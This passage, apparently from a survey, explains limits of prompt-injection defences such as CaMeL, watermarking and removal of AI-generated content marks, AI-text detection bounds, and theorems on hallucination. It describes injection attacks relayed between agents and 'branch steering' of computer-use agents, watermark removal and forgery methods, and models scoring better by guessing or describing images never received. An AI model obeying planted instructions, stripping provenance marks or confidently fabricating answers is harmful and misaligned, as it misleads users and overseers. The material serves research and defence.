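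Somebody has to write the policies, which Debenedetti and colleagues call an important limitation. Rules that are too strict lead to constant requests for approval, and people start to click "yes" without reading them. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, also point out that CaMeL checks each action as it happens, so it has no natural way to require that an agent which opens an incident ticket later closes it. Their extension checks the whole program before it runs and has the privileged model repair it if it breaks a rule.

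Simpler designs restrict agents more. Willison's *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) presents a collection of such designs by eleven researchers, and all of them prevent an agent from taking on arbitrary tasks. Meta's "rule of two" allows an agent only two of three things in a session without human approval: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Fogel thinks the rule helps limit damage but is not a complete defence, since researchers have already shown attacks that need only two of the three.

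### What CaMeL does not protect

CaMeL guarantees limits on the actions an agent can take, but it doesn't guarantee that the information the agent works with is true. An attacker who controls a web page can still make the quarantined model return a false summary of that page. The design also doesn't suit tasks in which untrusted text has to determine the actions, such as carrying out the requests in a colleague's e-mail.

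Tracking untrusted and secret data can also have gaps. Garby and colleagues describe a program that changes a variable only if an account balance is low. CaMeL tags the variable as secret when the program changes it but not when the program skips the change, even though the unchanged value also reveals that the balance is high. Another leak comes from the loop that retries a program after a policy blocks it. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit about a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal all of it. Programming-language researchers have known about the first kind of leak for decades and know how to close it. Garby and colleagues built an alternative and proved its information-flow guarantees in Lean. On the banking tasks, it was as useful as CaMeL run without policies. It resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

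The guarantee also fails when several agents work together, even if CaMeL protects each of them. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent reads a database, another sends messages, and a third coordinates them. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of all job applicants. The database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside address as well. The coordinator did not obey it, but pasted the summary, which included the instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and sent the data to both the colleague and the outside address.

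They proved that this weakness exists in practically any hierarchy of agents that handles untrusted data and lets agents pass text on freely. But on their version of AgentDojo, with CaMeL around each agent, only 0.2% of attacks succeeded on average. They propose giving agents two channels, one for instructions and one for data that never reaches the receiving agent's privileged model. With that change no attack succeeded, but the share of tasks completed on the professional test fell by a further 3.2 percentage points.

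Agents that operate a computer through its screen are the hardest case so far. They normally look at the screen after every click to decide what to do next, but CaMeL doesn't allow the privileged model to do this. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model, which can't see the screen, write out in advance what to do in every situation it could foresee. A typical plan had about 40 branches, compared with about four for an AgentDojo task. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance that leading models reach without the restriction.

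An attacker can still influence which branch the agent takes, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. Most plans include a step for closing cookie notices, so they placed a fake cookie notice in an advertisement, and the agent clicked on it and landed on the attacker's website. Policies are of little help here because they need actions with a meaning that a rule can refer to, such as "send an e-mail to this address", and "click at this point on the screen" has no such meaning. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes instead to limit which web requests each branch of a plan may trigger, and introduces a 101-task test for such defences. Foerster and colleagues checked the quarantined model's output against the page's code and against a second model, and found attacks that get past each check. They expect any protection of this kind for computer-use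 agents to be probabilistic.

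## Removing watermarks from AI-generated content

A watermark is a hidden statistical signal that a developer puts into AI-generated text, images or sound so that a detector can recognise them later. Anyone who wants to remove one already has the content and can alter it on their own computer as often as they like. The developer sees none of these attempts, so it can't respond by closing accounts or adding filters, as it can with jailbreaks. The developer's main advantage is a secret key that the attacker doesn't have.

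### How a text watermark works

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then drawing one at random. A watermark changes this draw. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping et al., 2023) proposed splitting the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list before each draw. The previous token determines the split, using a formula the developer can keep secret. The software then adds a fixed amount δ to the score of every green token, which makes the model more likely to pick one.

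With δ = 2, the odds of a green token rise by a factor of up to e², or about 7.4. If two words are equally likely and only one is green, the model picks the green one 88% of the time. But a model that gives "Obama" a 99.9% probability after "Barack" still writes "Obama" more than 99% of the time when that word is red. The watermark therefore comes mostly from places where several words are plausible, so a passage with few such places is only weakly marked.

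The detector doesn't need the model. It reconstructs the lists, counts the green tokens and computes

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)),

where T is the number of tokens, g is the number of green ones and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. The result is the number of standard deviations by which the green count exceeds what chance would produce. In one example from Kirchenbauer and colleagues, a text of 36 tokens should have contained 9 green ones by chance but contained 28, which is more than seven standard deviations too many. The probability of that happening in human writing is about 6 in 100 trillion. If the detector raises an alarm only when z exceeds 4, it should wrongly flag about 3 human texts in 100,000. At that setting it caught 98.4% of marked texts of 200 tokens.

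The watermark can survive substantial editing. Suppose half the vocabulary is green and a model writes 1,000 tokens, all of them green. An attacker who knows the lists and changes 200 tokens can turn at most 400 red, because each change also alters the list for the next token. That leaves at least 600 green tokens, compared with the 500 expected by chance, so z is still at least 6.3. Kirchenbauer and colleagues estimated that removing the watermark from a long text requires changing roughly a quarter of the tokens or more. This would be tedious for a person, but another language model can reword the whole text in seconds.

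Google's Gemini chatbot uses a different scheme, SynthID-Text, which Dathathri, See and colleagues described in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Nature, 2024). It chooses each token by a knockout tournament. The software draws candidate tokens using the model's ordinary probabilities, so a likely token enters many times, and pairs them off. In each round, a function gives every candidate a score of 0 or 1 based on a secret key and the last four tokens. The higher score in each pair wins, with ties settled at random. The detector averages the scores of a text's tokens over all the rounds. This average is about one half for ordinary text and higher for watermarked text.

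This scheme favours certain words in each place without favouring any word overall. For example, suppose two words are equally likely and the tournament has one round with two candidates. If the first word scores 1 and the second scores 0, the first wins unless both candidates are the second word, so its chance is three quarters. Another key would have been just as likely to favour the second word, so averaged over all keys, each word still has a chance of one half. Google also compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers across about 20 million Gemini responses, and their thumbs-up rates differed by only 0.01%.

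### The proof against strong watermarks

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, distinguish strong watermarks from weak ones. A strong watermark is one that no attacker with limited computing power can remove without significantly lowering the quality of the content. A weak watermark only has to survive a specified set of changes, for example edits to no more than a certain share of the words. Zhang and colleagues proved that strong watermarks can't exist under two assumptions:

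- The attacker can judge quality, meaning how well any given answer responds to the prompt.
- The attacker can make small random changes, a reasonable share of which preserve quality, and a chain of such changes can lead from any good answer to any other without passing through a bad one.

The attacker doesn't have to preserve the meaning. A student who wants to hand in an AI-written essay needs one that would get the same grade, and it may make different points. The attack runs as follows:

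1. Start from the marked text and note its quality.
2. Make a small random change.
3. Keep the new version if its quality is at least as high as at the start. Otherwise discard it and try another change.
4. Repeat until the result no longer depends on the starting text. Mathematicians call the number of steps this takes the mixing time.
5. The final text now has no connection with the secret key. A detector that rarely flags text written without the key will therefore rarely flag this one.

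The last step relies on the detector's low rate of false alarms. If the detector wrongly flags 10% of unmarked texts, the basic version of the theorem gives the attacker a success rate of about 45%. An extended version raises this to close to 90%, the highest rate possible, if the second assumption also holds for answers of lower quality. The attacker doesn't need to know the key, or even which watermarking scheme the developer used.

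The first assumption is hard to deny, because judging an essay is usually no harder than writing one, and the attacker can even use the watermarked model as the judge. The second assumption fails for a prompt with only one good answer, such as a sum, but a watermark also needs several good answers to choose from, so there would be no watermark to remove. Zhang and colleagues expect both assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve.

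The weaker point is the mixing time, whose length the theorem does not establish. Turning one good essay into an unrelated one by changing a few words at a time, with every intermediate version still good, could take an enormous number of steps. If it did, the attack would still work in theory but would be impractical to run in full. But the attacker can stop much earlier, as soon as the detector's score falls below its threshold, so the attack's practicality depends on how fast the watermark fades.

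### Tests of the random walk

Zhang and colleagues measured this by attacking three text watermarks on Meta's Llama 2 7B. A weaker model proposed changes to the text, and other models judged whether each new version was good enough to keep. GPT-4, which was not used in the attack, then compared the results with the originals. In the table, KGW is the scheme of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, Unigram is a variant of KGW proven to survive a limited number of edits, and EXP leaves the model's probabilities unchanged on average.

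| Watermark | Average z-score before | Average z-score after | GPT-4's verdict, from −1 to +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 6.2 | 1.6 | −0.09 |
| Unigram | 8.2 | 1.5 | −0.08 |
| EXP | 3.5 | 0.7 | −0.07 |

A verdict of −0.09 means that GPT-4 strongly preferred the original slightly more often than the altered text. This measure probably makes the attack look somewhat better than it was, because it counts slight preferences as zero and averages only texts on which the attack succeeded. GPT-4 could recognise poor writing, though. When the weaker model wrote 40 texts by itself, GPT-4 strongly preferred Llama's version every time. The quality checks were therefore essential, and the attacker got better text than the weaker model could have written alone.

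Unigram's proof of robustness covers a limited number of edits, and the random walk makes more, so the result doesn't contradict the proof. Zhang and colleagues also removed two image watermarks by redrawing small patches of each picture. The average probability of seeing a watermark signal that strong by chance rose from about 6 in a million to 6% for one watermark, and from 18 in a million to 21% for the other.

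These experiments make the theorem more relevant to practice than the proofs about prompt injection or image classifiers. The theorem's proof describes an attack that people can carry out, and a rough version of that attack worked in few enough steps to be practical.

### Invisible image marks and error-correcting codes

Also in 2023, Xuandong Zhao and colleagues proved a narrower result for invisible image marks that slightly alter a finished picture. Their attacker covers the mark with random noise and has an image generator clean up the result. Suppose that the marked and unmarked versions of a picture differ by a distance Δ, and that the noise has standard deviation σ. A detector that wrongly flags a share a of unmarked pictures can then catch at most a share

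Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) + Δ/σ)

of the marked ones, where Φ is the same function as in the proofs about image classifiers. With a = 1% and Δ = σ, the most it can catch is about 9%. The cleaning can't bring the mark back, because the generator has no information about it. A developer who makes the mark less visible reduces Δ, so the attacker needs less noise. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the proof covers only marks that make a small change to an existing picture. Some newer schemes shape the whole picture as the model generates it, so the marked and unmarked versions can differ a great deal.

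Cryptographers have proved that watermarks can meet other goals. In 2023 Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir constructed a text watermark that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, nobody can efficiently detect without the key. Even someone who queries the model many times can't tell its marked output from unmarked output, so the mark can't lower the quality in any way a reader could notice.

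Christ and Gunn made such marks more robust in 2024 with a new kind of error-correcting code. Ordinary error-correcting codes add redundancy to a message so that the receiver can read it even if part of it is garbled. In the new code, the encoded message looks random to anyone without the key, but someone with the key can recognise it even after random errors have changed or deleted a fixed share of its symbols.

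These watermarks are weak in Zhang and colleagues' sense, so the positive and negative results are compatible. A random walk eventually changes more than any fixed share of the text, and its changes needn't look like random errors. Hiding the mark doesn't stop the walk, since an attacker who can't tell whether the mark is gone can continue for longer. As with program obfuscation, researchers made progress by aiming for a weaker guarantee, but it is still unclear whether that guarantee is enough for the people who want watermarks.

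### Removal rates

Published results agree with the theorem. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues used a language model to repeatedly reword watermarked news passages of about 300 tokens. The detector, set to wrongly flag 1% of human texts, caught 99.3% of the watermarked passages before rewording and 9.7% after. Human raters gave about 70% of the reworded passages high marks for preserving the content, and 89% for grammar or text quality. In *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (2025), rewording also lowered the detection rates of all eight detectors tested, some of which looked for watermarks.

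For images, the best public evidence comes from a removal contest at NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine learning conference. The organisers' report, *A Technical Report on "Erasing the Invisible"* (Ding and colleagues, 2025), counts 2,722 submissions from 298 teams. On average, the five best teams removed the marks from at least 89% of the images while keeping the visual quality high. The winning team's account, *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues, 2025), gives the final scores for the two tracks, each with 300 images. The table shows the share of images in which the detector still found a mark when it was set to flag 0.1% of unmarked images by mistake.

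| What the teams knew | First place | Second place | Third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the watermark | 4.3% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| The method, but not its settings | 3.7% | 5.0% | 12.7% |

Knowing the watermarking method made little difference to the winners, although the tracks used different images and aren't strictly comparable. We would expect this from the theorem, since its attack works without that knowledge. However, teams could check their scores up to five times a day. An attacker without access to the detector gets no such feedback and may alter an image more than necessary to be sure the watermark is gone.

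Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that editing and rewording also weaken SynthID-Text, and they don't present the watermark as a complete solution. They add that rewording usually changes a text significantly. This offers some protection for a poem, where the exact wording matters, but almost none for a product review.

### Detecting AI text without a watermark

If a mark has gone, or the developer never added one, a detector has to rely on differences between the way models and people write. Sadasivan and colleagues proved a limit on how well this can work. They measure a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher score than a randomly chosen human text. Guessing achieves 0.5 and a perfect detector achieves 1. For any detector,

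AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2,

where TV is the total variation distance, as in the inseparability proof for prompt injection, but here between human and AI text.

TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources assign to any set of texts, so the share of AI texts that a detector flags can exceed the share of human texts it flags by at most TV. Adding up this limit over every possible false alarm rate gives the formula for the bound. With TV = 0.2, the bound is 0.68, which is much too low to justify accusing anyone of cheating. For a detector to catch 90% of AI texts while wrongly flagging 1% of human ones, TV must be at least 0.89.

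Sadasivan and colleagues also argued that TV will shrink as models learn to imitate people better. Their evidence is fairly thin. They estimated TV for four sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 model, after sorting the vocabulary into five groups and replacing each token with its group. The estimates fell as the models grew, but grouping tokens can only hide differences, so the true TV may not have fallen. Developers also train chatbots to write helpfully and politely, which isn't the same as training them to write like people.

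Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accepted the bound but replied that a detector can often examine more than one text. Someone who suspects that a social media account is a bot, for instance, can collect hundreds of its posts. For n independent samples from the same source, they proved that the total variation distance is at least

1 − 2 × exp(−n × TV²/2).

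With TV = 0.2 and n = 200, the exponent is −4 and the distance is at least 0.96. For example, suppose that 60% of a model's posts have some feature, such as a certain turn of phrase, compared with 40% of people's posts. One post is weak evidence, but among 200 posts the feature should appear about 120 times if a model wrote them and about 80 times if a person did, and random variation is rarely large enough to hide that difference. If the two sources are equally common, the best detector is wrong 40% of the time with one sample and less than 2% of the time with 200.

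The number of samples a detector needs grows with the inverse square of the total variation distance. If the distance fell from 0.2 to 0.02, the detector would need about 20,000 samples for the same guarantee. Detection remains possible in principle as long as any difference exists, but it can become useless in practice for someone who can't get enough samples.

The samples also have to be independent, but the 200 sentences of an essay share a topic and a style, so a feature in one sentence makes the same feature more likely in the next. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their proof to dependent samples with a number ρ, which is 0 for independent samples and 1 if the earlier samples completely determine what to expect of the next. If a whole document forms one dependent block, their formula gives no guarantee once ρ exceeds about half of TV (0.1 in this example), however long the document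 is. The argument also fails if a person wrote some of the posts and a model wrote the others.

Both theorems are correct, and they suit different users. A platform looking for bots has many posts from each account, while a teacher often has a single essay, and a wrong accusation would do serious harm. In Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments, examining two independent passages instead of one raised a simple detector's AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. Rewording the text lowered another detector's performance by about 15%, although that detector still did better on longer texts.

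The bound is also not an argument against watermarks. Sadasivan and colleagues note that it can be close to 1 for a watermarked model, because the watermark makes AI text different from human text. In effect, a watermark deliberately increases TV, and an attacker who removes the watermark lowers TV again.

### Marking under the EU's AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that machines can detect it. The marks need to be only as robust as is technically feasible, so the Act doesn't require the strong watermark that Zhang and colleagues ruled out. The rule took effect on August 2, 2026, and existing systems have until the end of the year to comply, according to AI World's *Anthropic starts watermarking Claude's output* (2026). A code of practice sets out how companies can comply. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic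 to start watermarking Claude-generated text, images* (2026) describes it as voluntary, and about 190 organisations have signed it.

Anthropic announced its text watermark, a version of SynthID-Text, in August 2026. *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) says that light editing probably won't remove the mark completely, but acknowledges that replacing every word will. The company adds that after such a rewrite it is "arguable" whether the text still counts as AI-generated. That is a fair point if a person did the rewriting, but less convincing if another model did, as in the attacks above.

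Anthropic's help page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, lists more cases where detection can fail. Heavy editing, paraphrasing, translation or mixing with other writing may make the mark undetectable, and very short passages don't contain enough of it. Some older models may not mark their text reliably when a developer changes the settings that control randomness. The mark is also sparse in factual passages and in most code, where the model has few free choices. If Claude only corrects the grammar of a person's essay, it may change too few words for the mark to be detected.

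Anthropic attaches a signed note to the metadata of images and other files, following an industry standard called C2PA. The signature makes the note hard to forge, but taking a screenshot or saving the file in another format removes it. A text watermark stays with the words when someone copies them, but an attacker may be able to imitate it.

Google has made visible marks on its generated content optional but kept the invisible SynthID mark. The United Nations University points out that Google's duty under Article 50 is wider than Anthropic's because Gemini also produces audio and video. Ordinary readers and viewers can't notice an invisible mark without a detector. In December 2026, Anthropic's text detector was still in private preview, open to organisations such as regulators, fact-checkers, researchers and schools, and to some businesses that have to check their own output.

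Without the key, outsiders have trouble confirming that a company watermarks its text. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) applied a published test to Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked. The test has the model repeat a short passage and then choose one of four words, and checks whether the passage shifts the choice as a watermark would. It found no sign of a watermark in any of ten configurations.

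A redesigned test did find a large shift in Fable's choices, 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.07 and 0.12 for two Claude models that had no watermark at the time. Anthropic later added watermarks to those two models, and one of them then showed a shift of the same size. But Desyatirikov had to call the planned test inconclusive because Fable had refused 44% of the requests, more often for some passages than for others, and an unwatermarked model from another company showed an equally large shift. For now, a regulator who wants to verify compliance probably needs access to the company's detector.

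### What a removable mark is good for

A watermark that a determined person can remove still identifies AI-generated content when nobody tries to remove it. Most people who paste a chatbot's answer into a document have no reason to run it through another model first to remove the watermark. Zhang and colleagues list several uses for weak watermarks, such as keeping AI-generated text out of the training data for new models and making cheating or misinformation more expensive or inconvenient. Weak watermarks are particularly well suited to filtering training data, because few people gain anything by getting their text past the filter, and the filter is still useful if it misses some.

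Watermark detectors also have a low rate of false alarms. At a threshold of z = 4, one should wrongly flag about 30 of a million human texts, whereas a detector with a 1% error rate would flag 10,000. Several detectors that look for typical AI phrasing have wrongly flagged the writing of non-native English speakers unusually often. A watermark detector avoids this problem because it looks for a pattern that depends on a key, which no group of people would reproduce by accident.

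Someone might deliberately forge a watermark. Sadasivan and colleagues queried a small watermarked model a million times and estimated the green lists of favored tokens that follow 181 common words. People could then use these lists to write text that the detector mistook for the model's, and the detector's AUROC fell from 99.8% to 1.3%. Each list in that scheme depends on one preceding token, whereas the published form of SynthID-Text uses four. This probably makes its pattern harder to learn, but Dathathri and colleagues list this kind of forgery among its weaknesses. An attacker could use it to make a company's model appear to have written something offensive.

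A detected mark is good evidence that a model handled the text, but it doesn't prove who wrote it. Anthropic warns that Claude may only have translated or proofread somebody else's work. The absence of a mark shows even less, because the author may have removed it or used a model that never adds one. Anyone can run an open-weight model without a watermark, and could do so even if strong watermarks were possible, so Zhang and colleagues' theorem matters less than it seems to. It mainly affects the best closed models, whose output an attacker can now use without a detectable watermark.

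Marking authentic photographs and recordings may be a better way to show which are genuine than marking AI-generated ones. Camera makers already use the C2PA standard to record where a picture came from. A photographer who wants people to believe a picture has good reason to keep this record attached, so it matters much less that the record is easy to remove. But most genuine pictures have no such record, so people can't treat every picture without one as fake.

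## Hallucination in language models

Unlike the other four problems, hallucination doesn't require an attacker. People who ask a model about history or medicine aren't trying to make it fail, so how often it hallucinates matters more to them than whether it ever does. Some proofs about hallucination show only that errors must exist, while others put a lower limit on the error rate.

### A truth that contradicts every model

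Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, treat a model as a program that gives one answer to each question, and the truth as a rule that assigns each question one correct answer. Their main proof applies to any collection of models that a program could list one after another. One such list contains every model that answers in polynomial time, meaning that the time it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. According to Xu and colleagues, this covers all existing language models. The proof uses diagonalization, a method with which Georg Cantor showed that some infinite sets are larger than others:

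1. List every model in the collection, at every stage of its training, as model 0, model 1, model 2 and so on.
2. List every possible question as question 0, question 1, question 2 and so on.
3. Put question 0 to model 0, question 1 to model 1, and so on down the lists.
4. Define the correct answer to each question as something other than the answer the model just gave.
5. Model 0 is then wrong about question 0, model 1 about question 1, and so on. No model on the list is right about everything.

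The result is stronger if the correct answer to each question must also differ from the answers of all earlier models on the list. Model 5 is then wrong about question 5 and every later question, so each model makes infinitely many errors. No program can list all computable models, but the argument also works for a list with only one model, so for any given model there is some set of correct answers that it fails to match.

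Step 4 chooses the correct answers so that every model gets at least one wrong. If question 0 is "What is the capital of France?" and model 0 answers "Paris", then "Paris" is defined as wrong. This shows that every model would be wrong in some conceivable world, a result close to the no free lunch theorems, but not that a particular model is wrong in ours. Xu and colleagues reply that their formal world is part of the real one, and they name real tasks that are too hard for polynomial-time models. One is to list every string of n characters that uses only two given letters. For n = 30 there are over a billion such strings, and the number doubles with each extra character, so every existing model must fail at some length. But a model that stops halfway, or says that the list is too long, hasn't stated a plausible falsehood.

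*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) uses Turing's halting problem instead of a truth constructed for the argument. If a model answered whether each program eventually stops, and was wrong about only finitely many programs, adding a table of the correct answers for those programs would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The model must therefore be wrong about infinitely many programs. The argument is sound, and whether a program stops is a real fact, but the argument requires the model to answer yes or no every time.

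### What these proofs count as a hallucination

Xu and colleagues define a hallucination as any answer that differs from the single correct one, so "I don't know" counts as a hallucination, and so does the right answer in different words. Most people would call neither a hallucination, and Xu and colleagues depart from their own definition when they acknowledge that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They add that whenever a model answers a question outside its training data, there is a possible world in which that answer is wrong, which is true, but also true of any person who answers a question.

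Their theorem for individual models assumes that a model learns about the truth only from examples of questions and answers. They say it doesn't apply to a model with a search engine or a database, and most widely used chatbots now have a search tool.

Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, objects to the definition too, and to the infinite list of questions. Real prompts and answers have a maximum length, so there are finitely many, and a model could in theory memorise every correct answer. In practice it couldn't, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^94 strings of 20 words, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A useful model therefore has to generalise from the questions it has seen to those it hasn't.

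Suzuki and colleagues (2025) reply most directly to the theorem in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They accept that a model must answer infinitely many questions wrongly, but prove that when questions come from a given distribution, the probability of an error can be made arbitrarily small if the training data are good and plentiful enough and the algorithms are suitable. The two results are compatible because the questions a model gets wrong can be infinite in number but rarely asked. For example, if only one question in a million is longer than 10,000 words, a model that answers all the shorter ones correctly errs on at most one question in a million, even if it gets every longer one wrong.

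Suzuki and colleagues' result implies that if models still hallucinate in practice, the cause is their data or training, not the limits of computation. But it doesn't guarantee that anyone can collect enough data, and Bowen Xu adds that it holds only while new questions resemble the training data. He thinks a generally intelligent system has to cope with a changing world, where no amount of past experience guarantees the next prediction, and concludes that some false generalisations are inevitable. A second model trained to detect the errors would have the same difficulty, since it also has to generalise. This is the philosophical problem of induction. It is hard to dispute, but it applies equally to people and can't be used to estimate the error rate.

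### Facts that appear only once

In 2024 Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved a result that gives a rate of hallucination for a base model, which has learned to imitate its training text but has had no further training as an assistant. They assume that everything in the training text is true and that the model writes without being given a question to answer.

The theorem requires the model to be calibrated. Calibration usually means that a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right, but Kalai and Vempala define it by what the model writes. They group together all the statements that the model is equally likely to produce, and call the model calibrated if it produces statements from each group as often as real documents contain them. Training a model to predict text pushes it towards this kind of calibration.

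Suppose that the training data contain 1,000 statements of somebody's birthday, and that 200 of them (20%) give a birthday that appears nowhere else in the data:

1. Remove one of the 1,000 statements at random. The chance that the other 999 don't contain the same birthday is 20%.
2. The next birthday statement from the same source should therefore also have about a 20% chance of being new. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.
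3. A calibrated model has to leave room for these unseen facts, so at least about 20% of the birthdays it writes are ones it never saw.
4. The model can't work out a stranger's birthday from anything else it knows. If it picks one of 365 dates, it is right about once in 365 tries.
5. So about 19.9% of the birthdays it writes are false.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, restate the general bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of false statements is at least

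M − C − 2K / (δ × U).

M is the missing mass, the chance that a new statement from the source is not in the training data. C measures how far the model is from perfect calibration, K is the largest possible number of true statements, and U is the number of possible statements not in the training data. If M is 20%, the model is perfectly calibrated, K is a ten-thousandth of U and δ is 1%, the last term is 2%. Then, with a probability of 99%, at least 18% of the statements the model writes are false.

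The formula also allows a poorly calibrated model to avoid hallucinating. A model that only repeats birthdays from its training data never invents one, but it gives no probability to the 20% of statements that are new. C is then 20%, and the bound falls to zero.

The bound is much weaker for facts that people repeat. Unlike an ordinary person's birthday, a well-known book or article is mentioned in many documents, so references to it rarely appear only once. Kalai and Vempala concluded that there is no statistical reason for a base model to invent such references. The same goes for arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule. This was a risky prediction in 2024, because invented references were already the most notorious kind of hallucination, but it has held up fairly well.

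### Scoring that rewards guessing

Kalai, Vempala and two colleagues returned to the subject in 2025 and rejected the conclusion that hallucination is inevitable, because a model can answer "I don't know". Their example is a program that uses a calculator and a fixed database of questions and answers, and never hallucinates because it says "I don't know" to everything else. The 2024 theorem still holds because it applies only to calibrated models, and this program isn't calibrated, since it doesn't imitate its training text.

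"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (2025) attributes the persistence of hallucination largely to the way developers test models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while a model that admits ignorance has none. Over a thousand such questions, the guessing model scores nearly three points more on average and looks better informed. Developers who select and train models for high scores therefore get models that guess.

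Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to tell the model how many. Choose a confidence level t, and let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t). A model that is right with probability p can expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering. This is above zero when p × (1 − t) is greater than (1 − p) × t, which simplifies to p > t. The best policy is therefore to answer whenever the model's confidence is above t and otherwise to abstain. For t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, for t = 0.75 it is 3, and for t = 0.9 it is 9. Ordinary benchmarks have a penalty of zero, which corresponds to t = 0, so any guess is worth making.

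OpenAI, where Kalai works, illustrated the problem with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older o4-mini is slightly more accurate than the newer model, but it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. With a penalty of one point per error, o4-mini would score −51 on a scale from −100 to 100, and the newer model would score −4.

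Training can also change how a model responds when the input it needs is missing. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, cites an OpenAI test in which the company's o3 model answered 86.7% of questions about images that the testers had deleted. OpenAI reported 9% for the later GPT-5. No theorem about computation or rare facts explains o3's rate, because avoiding the error only requires detecting that there is no image.

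The argument about scoring is persuasive, but it shifts some responsibility away from the companies. Although outsiders write most public benchmarks, each company chooses its own training rewards and could have penalised wrong answers at any time. The proposal also works only if a model's confidence is a good guide to whether it is right.

### What abstention costs

Even a model whose confidence is perfectly accurate has to give up some right answers to avoid wrong ones. Suppose such a model is given 1,000 questions, and its confidence in its answer is 95% for 400 of them, 60% for 300, and 20% for the other 300. The results depend on the minimum confidence at which it answers, as follows.

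| When the model answers | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 620 | 380 | 0 |
| When over 50% sure | 560 | 140 | 300 |
| When over 90% sure | 380 | 20 | 600 |

The first step removes 240 errors and loses only 60 right answers. The second removes another 120 errors but loses 180 right answers. Whether the second step is worthwhile depends on the user. A lawyer who needs a precedent would probably accept it, because an invented case can lead to sanctions while "I don't know" only means looking elsewhere, but someone who wants ideas for a pub quiz probably wouldn't. A single threshold can't suit both, which is a good reason to state t in the instructions, as Kalai and colleagues propose.

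A language model that declined to answer whenever it was uncertain would also be much less useful. Bowen Xu gives the example of a system that has read "1 + 1 = 2" and "x × 2 = x + x". People would want it to answer 1 × 2 even if that question was not in its training data.

### Models that say something new

In the 2024 theorem, calibration forces a model to invent facts. Das and Srivastava proved in May 2026 that, under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, giving up calibration isn't enough to avoid hallucination. They call a model innovative if it ever produces a statement that isn't in its training data. An innovative model hallucinates with a probability of at least 1 − K/U, whether or not it is calibrated.

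They also give a rate. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of false statements is at least

g × (1 − K / (δ × U)),

where g is the share of the model's statements that are new. For a model with g = 5%, and with the same values of K/U and δ as before, at least 4.95% of its statements are false. In other words, nearly everything new that it writes is wrong. More training data doesn't help unless it makes the model innovate less.

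The proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for strangers' birthdays, where a model has no basis for preferring one date to another, but clearly false for arithmetic. A model that has learned to add can correctly answer 14,159 + 26,535 = 40,694 even if it has never seen that sum. The theorem therefore has little bearing on anything a model can infer from its training data, which includes most of what makes a model useful.

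Das and Srivastava's experiment has a similar limitation. They trained very simple models, which choose each word based on the few words before it, on 2,350 short customer reviews. Human and AI judges then decided whether each generated text could be a review. The share of texts they rejected closely followed the share that were new. But these models are far too simple to make inferences, and the judges assessed whether a text made sense as a review, not whether it was true. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on truth could reduce hallucination while a model continues to innovate.

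The result still usefully extends the original claim by showing that calibration isn't the only cause of hallucination. For facts that can't be inferred, a developer can either have the model decline to answer or let it look them up.

### Limited memory

To abstain when it should, a model must be able to distinguish facts it has learned from facts it hasn't. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, argue that a model with limited memory can't always do this. Their argument is a more serious challenge than the earlier proofs to the reply that models can avoid hallucinating by abstaining.

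They consider random facts such as phone numbers, which nobody can infer from other facts. To make the task as easy as possible, they count every statement outside the training data as false, so a model that recognised exactly what it had read would make no mistakes. The model gives each statement a confidence score between 0 and 1, and loses points for scoring a fact low or a falsehood high.

Guo and Li prove that when facts are a tiny fraction of all plausible statements, the best strategy for a model with limited memory is to give every fact the same high score, give most falsehoods a score of zero, and give the remaining falsehoods the same score as the facts. Forgetting some facts or giving everything a middling score would be a worse use of the memory. If the model has b bits of memory per fact, the share of falsehoods that pass as facts is 2^(−b), which is a quarter at 2 bits and about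 one in a thousand at 10 bits.

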